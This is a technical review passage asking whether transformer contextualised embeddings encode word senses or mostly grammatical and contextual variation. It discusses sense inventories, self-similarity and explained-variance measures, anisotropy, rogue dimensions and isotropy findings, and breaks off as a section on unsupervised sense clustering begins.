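# Do contextualised embeddings track word senses or only variation in usage?

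## What a contextualised embedding is, and what would count as tracking a sense

A contextualised embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word. The word "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about a river and another in a sentence about a loan. A change of meaning usually changes the vector, but so can a change of grammar, topic, neighbouring words or text source. Differences from these other sources, which arise whether or not the meaning changes, are called contextual variance. Researchers compare vectors to find out how a model handles ambiguous words, and they often take a difference between two vectors as a sign that the model represents two meanings or concepts, but whether this is right depends on what made the vectors differ.

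A usage is one occurrence of a word in a text. A word sense is one of the separate meanings that a dictionary or similar inventory lists for a word. The question is how closely the differences between a model's vectors for a word's usages correspond to differences between the word's senses.

### From "bank" to a vector

Transformers are the type of neural network behind BERT (Google, 2018), GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and most large language models since. Given the sentence "By the river she sat down on the bank", a transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Bank" is common enough to be a single token. A rarer word may be split into several, in which case researchers usually average their vectors. The model then looks up the vector for "bank" in a table that holds one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. BERT and GPT-2 add a second vector that marks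 the token's position. The sum is the input vector, which has 768 numbers in the 12-layer versions of both models. It does not yet contain any information about the river.

The model adds context to each token's vector layer by layer. A layer is one round of processing that takes a vector for every token and returns a new one for each. Its central step is attention. The model computes a query from the current vector of "bank", and a key and a value from each token's vector, in each case by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix. The score for "river" is the dot product of its key with the query for "bank". A function called softmax turns the scores for all the tokens into positive weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to 1, and the model adds the weighted sum of the values, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, to the vector of "bank". (The layer does this with several sets of matrices in parallel, with some rescaling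 that does not matter here.) A small network then transforms each token's vector separately.

After one layer, the vector for "bank" may contain information from "river". After two, it may also contain information that "river" picked up from its own neighbours. This continues through to the output vector, which the model uses to compute its prediction. A single usage therefore has thirteen vectors in a 12-layer model, counting the input, and any of them can be used as its embedding. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, counts the input as layer 0 and uses it as a baseline because the model has not yet added any context.

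Older methods such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) learn a static embedding, a single vector for each word that stays the same in every sentence, something like layer 0. The survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) uses the term "meaning conflation deficiency" for the result, in which the river and money senses of *bank* share one vector. ELMo, released in 2018 some months before BERT, was among the first widely used systems to compute a separate vector for each use of a word. It joins the internal states of two recurrent networks, one processing the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left, rather than using a transformer.

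For ambiguous words, it matters which side of the word a model can take context from. BERT can use tokens on both sides, while GPT-2 can use only the token itself and those before it. In "The bank was steep and muddy" and "The bank was closed on Monday", GPT-2 computes the same vector for "bank" at every layer, because the only earlier word in both sentences is "The". BERT's two vectors can differ. GPT-2's vectors for "muddy" and "Monday" can also use "bank" as context, so they may hold the resolved meaning. Most large language models since have kept GPT-2's left-to-right design, so anyone who takes a vector at the ambiguous word has to make sure that the clue comes earlier in the text, or look at a later token.

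Researchers mostly compare two vectors u and v using cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A raw cosine needs to be compared with a baseline, because the vectors of many models lie in a narrow range of directions (anisotropy) and even unrelated words can have a high cosine.

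### What training rewards

BERT and GPT-2 are trained without sense labels. BERT's training hides some of the words in a text and scores the model on the probability it assigns to them; GPT-2's does the same with the next word. Training adjusts the matrices to raise these probabilities, which favours storing in the vectors any information about the context that helps. A word's sense often helps, since "bank" in the financial sense makes "loan" more likely nearby, but so do grammar, topic and the style of the text.

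For *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022) trained an ELMo model on about 127 million words of American English from the 1960s to the 2000s. When they reduced the vectors for "phone" to two dimensions, the usages fell into three groups, although the meaning was the same throughout. "Phone" was the subject of the sentence in one group, as in "Then the phone rang", an object in another, and the first half of a compound such as "phone number" in the third. The vectors for "cell" from the 2000s also fell into three groups, but these matched the senses of prison cell, biological cell and mobile phone. The researchers read only about twenty usages from the core of each group, so the plots reveal little about the usages in between. They do show that the same model can group one word's usages by meaning and another's by grammar.

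A vector may also encode fewer distinctions than a dictionary does. Kilgarriff (2008), in *I don't believe in word senses*, notes that one learner's dictionary separates "knife" the weapon from "knife" the piece of cutlery, while another gives a single sense covering a bladed object. In "He put the knife back in the drawer", a model may predict the neighbouring words about equally well without distinguishing the two senses, and then training does little to make it distinguish them.

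### Sense lists and where they draw the line

Most tests in this field take their senses from WordNet, Princeton University's lexical database, which lists numbered senses for English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. SemCor is a companion collection of texts in which a Princeton team labelled each such word by hand with a WordNet sense. The system in *LIAAD at SemDeep-5 Challenge* (2019) uses these labels to give senses vectors. It runs the SemCor sentences through a language model and averages the vectors of all usages with the same sense label to get a centroid. Starting from these centroids, the system builds vectors for more than 117,000 WordNet senses. One can then compare the vector of a new usage with each of its word's sense vectors and pick the closest.

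The labels are less reliable than such a procedure suggests. *Measuring Word Meaning in Context* (Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord, 2013) collects figures on how often human annotators chose the same sense for the same usage. They agreed 78.6 per cent of the time for SemCor, and between 66.5 and 72.5 per cent for three other English projects with finely divided senses. Switching dictionaries does not seem to help much. In OntoNotes, a later corpus, merging senses until annotators agreed brought most words above 90 per cent, but the verb "leave" stayed below that level after several attempts to divide its senses. When a model's answer differs from the label on a fine-grained test, it may therefore be the kind of answer a second annotator would have given.

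One difficulty is that words are ambiguous in different ways. In homonymy, unrelated meanings share a form, as in "river bank" and "savings bank". In polysemy, one word has related meanings, as when "newspaper" refers to an object that costs 25p or a company that sacks its staff. *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability* (McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk, 2016) describes a continuum. At one end is "crane", which can mean a bird or a lifting machine. Verbs like "paint" (a picture, a room, a mural on a house) are somewhere in the middle. At the other end are vague words such as "aunt", which covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without speakers needing to choose between them.

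The linguist Alan Cruse drew a related distinction in 1986, which *CoSimLex* (2019) presents as a compromise between linguists who believed in discrete senses and linguists who thought them an illusion. Context can select one of a word's senses, as when "bank" means a financial institution in a sentence about depositing money and a slope in a sentence about a rabbit climbing. Context can also modulate a single sense by emphasising part of it. "Bike" has the same sense whether someone is oiling a bike or drying it off, but oiling concerns the moving parts and drying concerns the frame and saddle. Selection and modulation usually happen together. A vector that changed only under selection would separate senses as a dictionary does. If the vector also changes under modulation, the change reflects something real about meaning but is not evidence of a second sense.

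Linguists have tests for telling ambiguity from generality. Kilgarriff discusses one of the better ones, which uses sentences like "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes". Both may have brought a fish, or both a medieval weapon, but the sentence cannot mean one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. If Tom raised his hand and so did Dick, one may have raised the left and the other the right, so "hand" is merely general. The test works well on clear cases but is much less useful for "bean" (the plant or the food), where it is unclear whether we can say that Ellen and Harry both bought beans if one bought seedlings and the other bought food. The editors of four English learners' dictionaries divided "bean", "charming" and "disappear" into senses differently.

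### The case against discrete senses

Kilgarriff's 1997 paper bases its argument on how modern dictionaries are made. A lexicographer calls up every line in a corpus that contains the word and sorts the lines into clusters, so that lines in the same cluster have much in common with each other and little with the rest. The lexicographer then tries to work out what the lines in each cluster share, and finally writes a definition. On this account, usages are the basic objects and senses are abstractions from clusters of usages. How the lines cluster depends on the purpose of the clustering, and Kilgarriff holds that without a purpose there are no word senses.

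Kilgarriff's example is "handbag". The British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, has 715 instances, and about 97 per cent are plain references to a bag. The rest include the handbag as a weapon (often Margaret Thatcher's) and "handbag" as a label for a kind of dance music around 1990. A dictionary lists a cluster of uses as a sense when it is frequent enough and readers could not easily have predicted it from the uses already listed. Neither of these qualified for a general dictionary, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would have listed the music. The same word thus has different senses for different readers. A single word picked to make a point does not show how often the problem arises in practice. Kilgarriff also grants that "pike" is close to a limiting case, since almost anyone who cares about a sentence containing the word will care whether it means the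 fish.

Cruse's later work loosens the idea of a sense in another way. As Koutsomitopoulou (2003), in *Computational Ling*, summarises the chapter *Aspects of the micro-structure of word meanings* (2000), Cruse held that words differ in how much they depend on context. Some are nearly independent of it, while others take most of their meaning from it. Kutuzov and colleagues use Cruse's term "sense nodules" for the groups in their plots, and quote his definition of them as "lumps of meaning with greater stability under contextual changes". A nodule need not have a sharp boundary. Croft and Cruse (2004), in *Polysemy*, revised the account again. They allow sharp boundaries, but hold that people draw them when they use a word, rather than retrieving the word from memory already divided into senses. In "John moored the boat to the bank", for example, people separate the river meaning from the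 other meanings of "bank" on that occasion.

Erk and colleagues asked ordinary speakers to rate word meanings. In one task people saw a sentence and rated how well each WordNet sense of a word applied to it. In another they saw two sentences containing the same word and rated how similar its meaning was in the two, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). Eight people rated each item in the main round. They used the middle of the scale as well as the ends. They often gave high ratings to several senses of one usage, and this remained true when WordNet's senses were merged into coarser ones. When converted to distances, the similarity ratings also obeyed the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from usage A to usage C was never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Distances between points in a space do the same, which gives some support to describing meaning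 by positions rather than by labels. The raters were deliberately untrained, because training might have pushed them towards all-or-nothing answers. The results therefore reflect speakers' intuitions, and trained lexicographers might well divide the same sentences more cleanly.

Some words divide into senses more easily than others, a property McCarthy and colleagues call partitionability. The group, which included two people who had worked on the rating study, points out that raters gave mostly clear-cut answers for some words and mostly middling ones for others. When people were asked to paraphrase "post" in a sentence about fence posts, they wrote "pole" and "stake", and for a post advertised in February they wrote "position" and "job". For a border post, they wrote "crossing" and "station", and someone wrote "fence". Any model will appear to separate senses more cleanly when tested on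 words that divide easily, like "crane", than on words that don't, like "paint".

Lexicographers can defend a sense list as a tool without claiming that senses exist. Hanks raises the doubt about whether they do in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, after more than thirty years of writing and editing definitions. People use dictionaries to settle arguments about what words mean, so a dictionary has to assign each use to one sense or another, whether or not the word's usage divides that clearly. Its editors choose the divisions for particular readers. A translator needs different ones, made where the second language has two words for the first language's one. It seems to me that this defends dictionaries well but gives little reason to judge a model by any single one of them.

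<br>

### Four things that "the model encodes senses" can mean

The claim that a model encodes word senses can mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The fixed-list claim is that the model has a small number of vectors for a word, one for each sense, and gives each usage one of them. Ethayarajh put the question in this form. If the claim were true, every financial usage of "bank" would have nearly the same vector, and the rest of the sentence would affect that vector only by determining the sense.

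The clustering claim holds only that a word's vectors fall into separate groups that match its senses, and that one can find these groups without sense labels, so vectors may still vary within a sense. "Cell" fits the claim, but "phone" does not. If a sense is nothing but a cluster of usages, however, then the three groups of "phone" are three senses and the claim can never fail. Kutuzov and colleagues accept that a strictly distributional view has this consequence. Kilgarriff's version avoids it by making senses relative to a purpose, so groups that help to predict words may be senses for that purpose without being the ones a dictionary reader wants. *Coupled Usage-Sense Processes* (2026) describes the separate methods that research on how words change over time uses to compare usages and to follow senses.

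The readout claim is that a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover the sense from the vector after being trained on labelled usages. Probing rests on the premise, stated by Ethayarajh, that if a simple linear model can predict a property accurately, the vectors must already contain that information. The result depends heavily on the labels, because they train the probe to pick up some differences and ignore others.

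The use claim is true only if the model's later computation relies on the sense information in the vector. Information can be present in a vector without affecting the model's later predictions.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how these can differ. Suppose the first coordinate of the vector for "bank" is about 10 when the word is a subject and about −10 when it is an object, and the second is about 1 for the financial sense and about −1 for the river sense. Suppose also that the four resulting kinds of usage, near (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), are equally common.

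The fixed-list claim fails, because each sense has two quite different vectors. The clustering claim also fails. K-means, a standard clustering method, aims to minimise the squared distance from each usage to the centroid of its group. That distance is about 1 if usages are divided by grammar and about 100 if they are divided by sense, so k-means set to find two groups will return subjects and objects. Similarly, two subjects with different senses have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while a subject and an object with the same sense have a cosine similarity of −0.98. But the readout claim holds perfectly. A probe needs only to check whether the second coordinate is above or below zero, although that coordinate accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance.

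Whether the use claim holds depends on the next layer. If its matrices multiply the second coordinate by 50, the sense may decide whether the model predicts "loan" or "mud". If they multiply it by zero, the sense has no effect. The probe would score equally well in both cases, so an experimenter would have to change the coordinate from 1 to −1, leave everything else alone and see whether the prediction changes.

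## Measurements of how much a word's vectors vary, and how anisotropy distorts them

The fixed-list claim is the easiest of the four to test with geometry, because it implies that usages with the same sense have almost identical vectors. Ethayarajh looked for this pattern in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 in 2019 and did not find it. That conclusion has held up fairly well, but the measurements behind it are harder to interpret than they first appear, partly because a few coordinates dominate the similarity scores in many layers.

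### Self-similarity and the random-pair baseline

Ethayarajh took sentences from a series of public tests of sentence similarity (2012 to 2016), in which the same words recur in many sentences, and kept the words that occur in at least five different contexts. The first measure is self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's own vectors. For a word w with n usages, whose vectors at some layer are x₁, …, xₙ, it is

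SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(xⱼ, xₖ).

A static embedding has a self-similarity of 1. The value falls as different contexts pull the vectors apart.

Anisotropy makes raw self-similarity hard to interpret. Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts, which would be about 0 if the vectors had no preferred direction. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of any two words point in almost the same direction. If random pairs average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that usages of one word are less alike than usages of different words. Ethayarajh therefore estimated a baseline for each layer from 1,000 random usages and subtracted it from the raw self-similarity.

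After this subtraction, self-similarity still fell from the lower to the upper layers of all three models, and it was nearly zero in GPT-2's last layer. Stopwords, which are very common function words, had the lowest values. In ELMo the bottom five were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". Ethayarajh argued that these words have few senses, so a model with one vector per sense would give them few different vectors, and that the variety of their contexts must cause the variation instead. Dictionaries list many uses of "of" and "to", so the argument is less convincing for them than for "and" and "the".

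The models also differed in how context changed the vectors. In ELMo's upper layers, the vectors of words in the same sentence became more similar, which suggests that each vector was absorbing information common to the whole sentence. In BERT's upper layers, they became less similar but remained more similar than the vectors of random pairs of words. In GPT-2, the vectors of two words from the same sentence were no more similar than those of two words from different sentences.

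The second measure, maximum explainable variance (MEV), asks how well a single direction can account for all of a word's vectors. One stacks the vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the vectors extend along successive perpendicular directions. Then

MEV(w) = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

Ethayarajh treated this as an upper limit on how well a static embedding could replace the word's contextualised ones, and again subtracted a baseline computed from random words. The average was below 5 per cent in every layer of all three models. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab blog, Ethayarajh illustrated the conclusion with "mouse": BERT makes vectors that are highly specific to each context, rather than one vector for the rodent and another for the device.

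### What a small first component rules out

Suppose the fixed-list claim were exactly true of a word with k equally common senses whose vectors are all the same distance apart. Its usages would occupy only k points, which span k − 1 dimensions, so the first component would explain 1/(k − 1) of the variance around their mean. That share is 100 per cent for two senses, 25 per cent for five and slightly over 5 per cent for twenty. ELMo and BERT had average MEVs below 5 per cent even before the subtraction, which is hard to reconcile with a short list of exact vectors.

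The result for GPT-2 is less clear. Its raw MEV averaged around 30 per cent in layers 2 to 11 and fell below 5 per cent only after Ethayarajh subtracted a similar figure for random words. The two figures are percentages of different variances, so their difference is not a percentage of anything. For GPT-2, the stopwords are therefore better evidence against a fixed list than the MEV is.

None of this shows that a word's senses fail to form separate groups. A calculation with numbers invented for this report shows why. A word has two equally common senses, and its vectors have 768 dimensions. The centres of the two senses are 10 units apart, and usages scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Each centre lies 5 units from the overall mean, which adds 5² = 25 to the variance along the line joining them. The variance is therefore 26 in that direction and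 1 in each of the other 767, for a total of 793. The first component explains only 26/793, or 3.3 per cent, of the variance, even though the centres are 10 standard deviations apart.

This word is highly context-specific by the standard of the 2019 result, yet assigning each usage to the nearer centre sorts them almost perfectly. A usage is missorted only if the scatter moves it more than 5 standard deviations towards the wrong centre, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. Given enough usages, k-means would also find the two groups without labels, because the direction between the centres has much more variance than any other. The clustering claim is therefore true of this word, even though the fixed-list claim is false.

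In real vectors, unlike in the example, contextual variance tends to concentrate in certain directions, as it did in the subject, object and compound groups of "phone", and one of those directions may easily account for more variance than the difference in sense does. The example shows only that a word can have a low MEV and still form clear sense clusters. Determining whether a word does form them requires clustering its vectors.

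The same example shows the limits of measures that average over pairs, such as self-similarity. Two usages with the same sense are about 39.2 units apart on average, and two with different senses about 40.4, a difference of 3 per cent. If one pair of each kind is drawn at random, the same-sense pair is closer only about four times in five. Sorting by centres is much more accurate because each centre averages many usages, which cancels out most of the scatter. The silhouette score, a common measure of cluster quality, compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Its maximum is 1, but it would be about 0.03 for these two senses, even though they are almost perfectly separable.

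### Variance around the mean or around zero

It is also uncertain whether the published percentages measure variation around zero or around the mean. Ethayarajh's formula uses the singular values of the vectors without subtracting their mean, whereas the usual definition of variance subtracts it first. According to the blog post, an MEV of 100 per cent would mean no contextualisation at all, which is true only if the mean is not subtracted. Identical vectors lie on a single line through zero, so one direction explains them completely, but they have no variance around their mean.

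The numbers fit the second reading better. When vectors all have the same length and their mean is not subtracted, the first component must explain a share of the variance at least equal to their average cosine, because the direction of the mean vector alone accounts for that much. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found average cosines between random words of 0.22 to 0.51 in layers 2 to 12 of BERT. Usages of the same word are more alike than that, so without centring, the raw MEV of a typical word in these layers should be well above 20 per cent, but Ethayarajh reports averages below 5 per cent. The bound is looser when vectors differ in length, but they would have to differ enormously to explain this gap.

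A second invented word shows how much the result can depend on whether variance is measured from zero or from the mean. Suppose its mean vector has length 100, and its usages vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 dimensions. Two usages then have a cosine of about 0.93. Measured from zero, the first principal component explains 93 per cent of the variance, and a static embedding would be a good replacement for the contextualised vectors. Measured from the mean, it explains only 1/768, or 0.13 per cent, because the variation is equal in all directions. If the published figures are measured from the mean, they describe how usages are spread around it, and cannot show that a static embedding would be a poor replacement.

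One can separate the two quantities by splitting the average squared length of a word's vectors into the squared length of their mean and the variance around that mean. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) does roughly this with more than 10 million embeddings from models of under a billion parameters. It links a token's variance to the length of its mean vector, as one would expect in a layer where all vectors have similar lengths.

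The low averages for BERT suggest that Ethayarajh measured variance around the mean, although a less direct piece of evidence seems to suggest otherwise. Ethayarajh used each word's first principal component as a static embedding, and the version from BERT's first layer scored 0.315 on SimLex-999, a set of human similarity ratings, against 0.194 for GloVe. A direction of variation around the mean would seem an odd choice for representing a word's general meaning, so the good score suggests that Ethayarajh had not subtracted the mean. But *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) reports that the average of a text's vectors points almost the same way as their first principal component after centring. If that also holds for the usages of a single word, either method would produce a usable static embedding, and the score would not show which one Ethayarajh used.

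### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel asked which coordinates produce the high cosines. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|), so they measured each coordinate's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. In the transformers, one to three of the 768 coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, usually supplied most of the average cosine. If anisotropy were spread evenly across the whole space, each coordinate would supply about 0.13 per cent.

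The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in cosine from pair to pair (r²) is still explained by cosines computed without the top one or top three coordinates.

| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top coordinate | r² without the top one | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
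| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and XLNet is another transformer from 2019. In layer 11 of BERT, removing a single coordinate changes almost completely which pairs count as similar. (Timkey and van Schijndel also report results without the top five coordinates, but for every transformer layer these match the results for three to the last decimal place. That looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

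A rogue dimension can dominate cosine similarity because its values lie far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were exactly 180 in every vector, two usages with nothing else in common would still have a cosine of 0.986. The coordinate also varies a great deal, so it controls the differences in cosine between pairs as well as the average cosine.

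Subtracting a random-pair baseline does not correct this distortion. Suppose that a rogue coordinate has the same value in every vector and makes up 90 per cent of the squared length. In the remaining coordinates, suppose that usages of one word have a cosine of 0.6 and random pairs a cosine of 0. The full cosines are then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the word and 0.9 for random pairs. The adjusted self-similarity is only 0.06, so the word appears almost completely context-specific, although its usages are similar in the remaining coordinates. The subtraction removes the 0.9 that the rogue coordinate adds, but it leaves the differences between cosines at a tenth of their original size. This may explain much of the near-zero self-similarity that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's last layer.

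In an appendix, Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements before and after removing the five most dominant coordinates from each layer. Before the removal, usages of one word in GPT-2 and XLNet appeared no more alike than random tokens. Afterwards, same-word similarity was consistently high in every layer of every model, and the average cosine of random pairs never exceeded 0.25. Vectors therefore retain information about which word they belong to up to the top layer, which weakens the view that upper layers replace a word's identity with its context. The result does not support the fixed-list claim, because vectors can vary considerably within each sense even when their average similarity is high. The measurements also do not test whether that variation follows senses.

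The rogue dimensions seem to carry little information about meaning. Many of them respond strongly to full stops or to the first position in the input. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine hardly changed the predictions. This mismatch between influence on cosine and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Kovaleva and colleagues in which removing outlier dimensions from BERT harmed the model. Still, the GPT-2 and XLNet results are a reason for caution about the use claim, since two vectors can look similar because of coordinates that barely affect the model's predictions.

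The remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel recommend is standardisation. For each coordinate, one subtracts its mean over a corpus and divides by its standard deviation,

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

which gives all coordinates the same mean and spread. They tested it by averaging each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and comparing the cosines between words with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardised vectors agreed better with the ratings in nearly every layer, the early layers of BERT being the exception, and the apparent decline in the final layers disappeared. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

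This test averages over a word's usages, so it shows that standardised vectors represent whole words better but cannot show that they separate senses. Standardisation also gives every coordinate equal weight, which may amplify noise in coordinates where the model stores little information.

### Isotropy within clusters

Average cosine is a questionable measure of anisotropy. *IsoScore* (2021), by Rudman and colleagues, points out that it depends heavily on the mean of the data. Subtracting the mean from any set of vectors brings the average cosine between random pairs near 0, however unevenly the vectors are spread. Points on a single line through zero, half on each side, would score as perfectly isotropic. In GPT-2 the mean vector has entries from −32 to 198, so a high average cosine there may reflect where the vectors are centred more than how they are distributed.

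Rudman and colleagues propose an alternative, also called IsoScore, that compares variances. It rotates the data onto their principal components, lists the variance along each, and measures how far this list is from a list of equal numbers. A score of 1 means that the variance is the same in all directions, and a score near 0 means that it is concentrated in very few. Subtracting the mean does not change the score. The invented word with two senses 10 standard deviations apart has an IsoScore of about 0.57, compared with 1 for the same scatter without the two senses.

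As this suggests, a word's vectors should be somewhat anisotropic if its senses form clusters. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that clustering and isotropy conflict, because good clusters need short distances between members of a group while isotropy favours long distances between all points. When they trained sets of embeddings on four classification tasks, silhouette scores rose as IsoScores fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Their strongest claim, that a set of points cannot both have well-defined clusters and be isotropic, goes too far, since three tight, equally large clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle have equal variance in every direction of the plane. But the argument holds for the vectors of one word, because a perfectly even arrangement of tight clusters in 768 dimensions would need at least 769 clusters, and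 no ordinary word has that many senses.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that the vectors of models such as BERT form isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and are isotropic within them. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) drew on this finding in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* to test methods that force the whole space to be isotropic, and their experiments gave little reason to use them.

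Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, confirmed the finding for only some models. They clustered the vectors of many different words with k-means, shifted each cluster to have a mean of zero, and recomputed a measure of isotropy whose maximum is 1. With 20 clusters, the measure rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa. They call both resulting spaces almost isotropic, which seems generous for BERT. For GPT-2 the value stayed below 10⁻⁴⁰, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had reported. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect the results differ because the earlier study used cosine, since GPT-2's vectors lie along a line even after centring, and random pairs on such a line can have an average cosine near 0.

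These clusters divide the whole vocabulary, and most contain punctuation marks. This local isotropy is therefore not evidence that a single word's usages divide by sense.

In another experiment, Rajaee and Pilehvar tested that question more directly, using verbs from SemCor that had at least two senses with ten or more usages each. They measured the average distance from one usage of a verb to others with the same or a different tense and the same or a different sense. In BERT, the average was 13.4 when both matched, 14.2 when only the sense differed and 14.9 when only the tense differed, so a change of tense moved a verb's vector further than a change of sense. The order was the same in RoBERTa. In GPT-2, usages with the same tense were slightly closer together when their senses differed (48.2) than when their senses matched (48.8).

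Rajaee and Pilehvar then removed the dominant directions of each cluster. In BERT, the average distance became 10.31 between uses with the same sense and tense, 10.32 when only the tense differed and 10.50 when only the sense differed. GPT-2 now also placed different senses slightly further apart than different tenses (9.53 against 9.49). The original vectors already contained the sense information, but variance from grammar and other sources obscured it. These averages are not enough to determine how well the vectors separate the senses. The gap between senses is 6 per cent of the distance in the original BERT vectors and 2 per cent in the cleaned ones. The two-sense example had almost perfect separation with a gap of 3 per cent, but gaps this small can also occur when senses overlap heavily.

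The cleaning does not seem to have helped much with senses. It raised BERT's score on a sentence-similarity benchmark from 47 to 66, but raised accuracy only from 60 to 61 per cent on Word-in-Context, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

### Whether newer models are anisotropic

After these early results, researchers debated whether anisotropy was unavoidable in transformers. In 2024 Godey and colleagues traced it to self-attention itself. The same year, in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer identified a counterexample in the larger models of Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The final normalisation step in these models learns to make the vectors isotropic. A transformer can evidently avoid anisotropy, although most of those tested since have not.

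Parupudi measured the geometry of nineteen models that turn sentences into vectors, from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and counted a model as crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the total variance. Nine were crowded, including the general-purpose language models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, as well as GPT-2, in which one coordinate held 41 per cent. Developers had trained nearly all of the other ten specifically to give similar sentences a high cosine. The multilingual version of BERT was an exception, as it was not crowded even though it lacked this training. E5-Mistral had the training but was still crowded.

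In the crowded models, cosines had a rank correlation of 0.32 with human labels of sentence similarity and related properties. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised this to 0.42, while removing ten random directions made little difference. In the well-spread models, removing the ten highest-variance directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carry useful information. A correction that helps one model may therefore harm another, so it makes sense to inspect the variances before choosing one. These results are for whole sentences and may not carry over to usages of a word.

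Studies of individual tokens find anisotropy in recent models too. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that neither BERT nor any tested version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, has isotropic word vectors. In Llama, the average cosine similarity rises sharply in the second layer, drops, stays fairly level through the middle layers and, in most versions, rises towards the end. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the input token embeddings of six large models and finds about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as in the next most anisotropic model.

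Anisotropy depends on the text as well as the model. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) finds that, with token frequencies held constant, models become more anisotropic as the input becomes less compressible, meaning less repetitive and predictable. A baseline estimated on one corpus may therefore be wrong for another. This is a problem for comparisons across genres or periods, where texts differ in how repetitive and predictable they are.

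The causes of anisotropy are still under study. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, attribute part of it to word frequency and part to the directions that training amplifies. They tracked tokens' input vectors through training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of left-to-right models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved within a much smaller region than those of rare tokens. The difference was weak in EuroBERT, a recent multilingual relative of BERT. They also suggest that the dominant directions may largely encode syntax. If so, the most visible structure in a set of vectors will mostly reflect grammar and frequency, as it did with the verb tenses.

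Isotropy is not a sign of a better model either. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models under varied settings and found that no geometric measure they tried reliably predicted performance. They looked most closely at measures of the matrix that turns final vectors into word predictions, and these depended strongly on training choices such as batch size. They advise comparing geometry only between models trained under matched settings, and BERT's settings did not match those of GPT-2 or Llama.

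In some recent models, useful clusters form as isotropy suddenly drops. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, gave multiple-choice questions to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the vector of the last token at every layer. IsoScore rose through the early layers and then dropped sharply from one layer to the next (between layers 23 and 24 in Qwen3-8B). On one set of questions, k-means groups agreed poorly with the correct answer letters before the drop (0.16 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives 0) and closely after it (0.88). The silhouette score after the drop was still only 0.27, so here too k-means could find the groups despite a modest silhouette. When Coskun and colleagues intervened to keep the vectors isotropic, the clusters failed to form properly and accuracy fell. However, these clusters correspond to answers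 A, B, C and D, which the task imposes on the model, whereas a word in running text comes with no such list of options.

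## Clustering a word's occurrences without sense labels

To test the clustering claim, researchers run a clustering algorithm on a word's vectors, without sense labels, and compare the groups it returns with the word's senses. They call this kind of grouping word sense induction. (Word sense disambiguation is the related task of choosing the right sense from a given list.)

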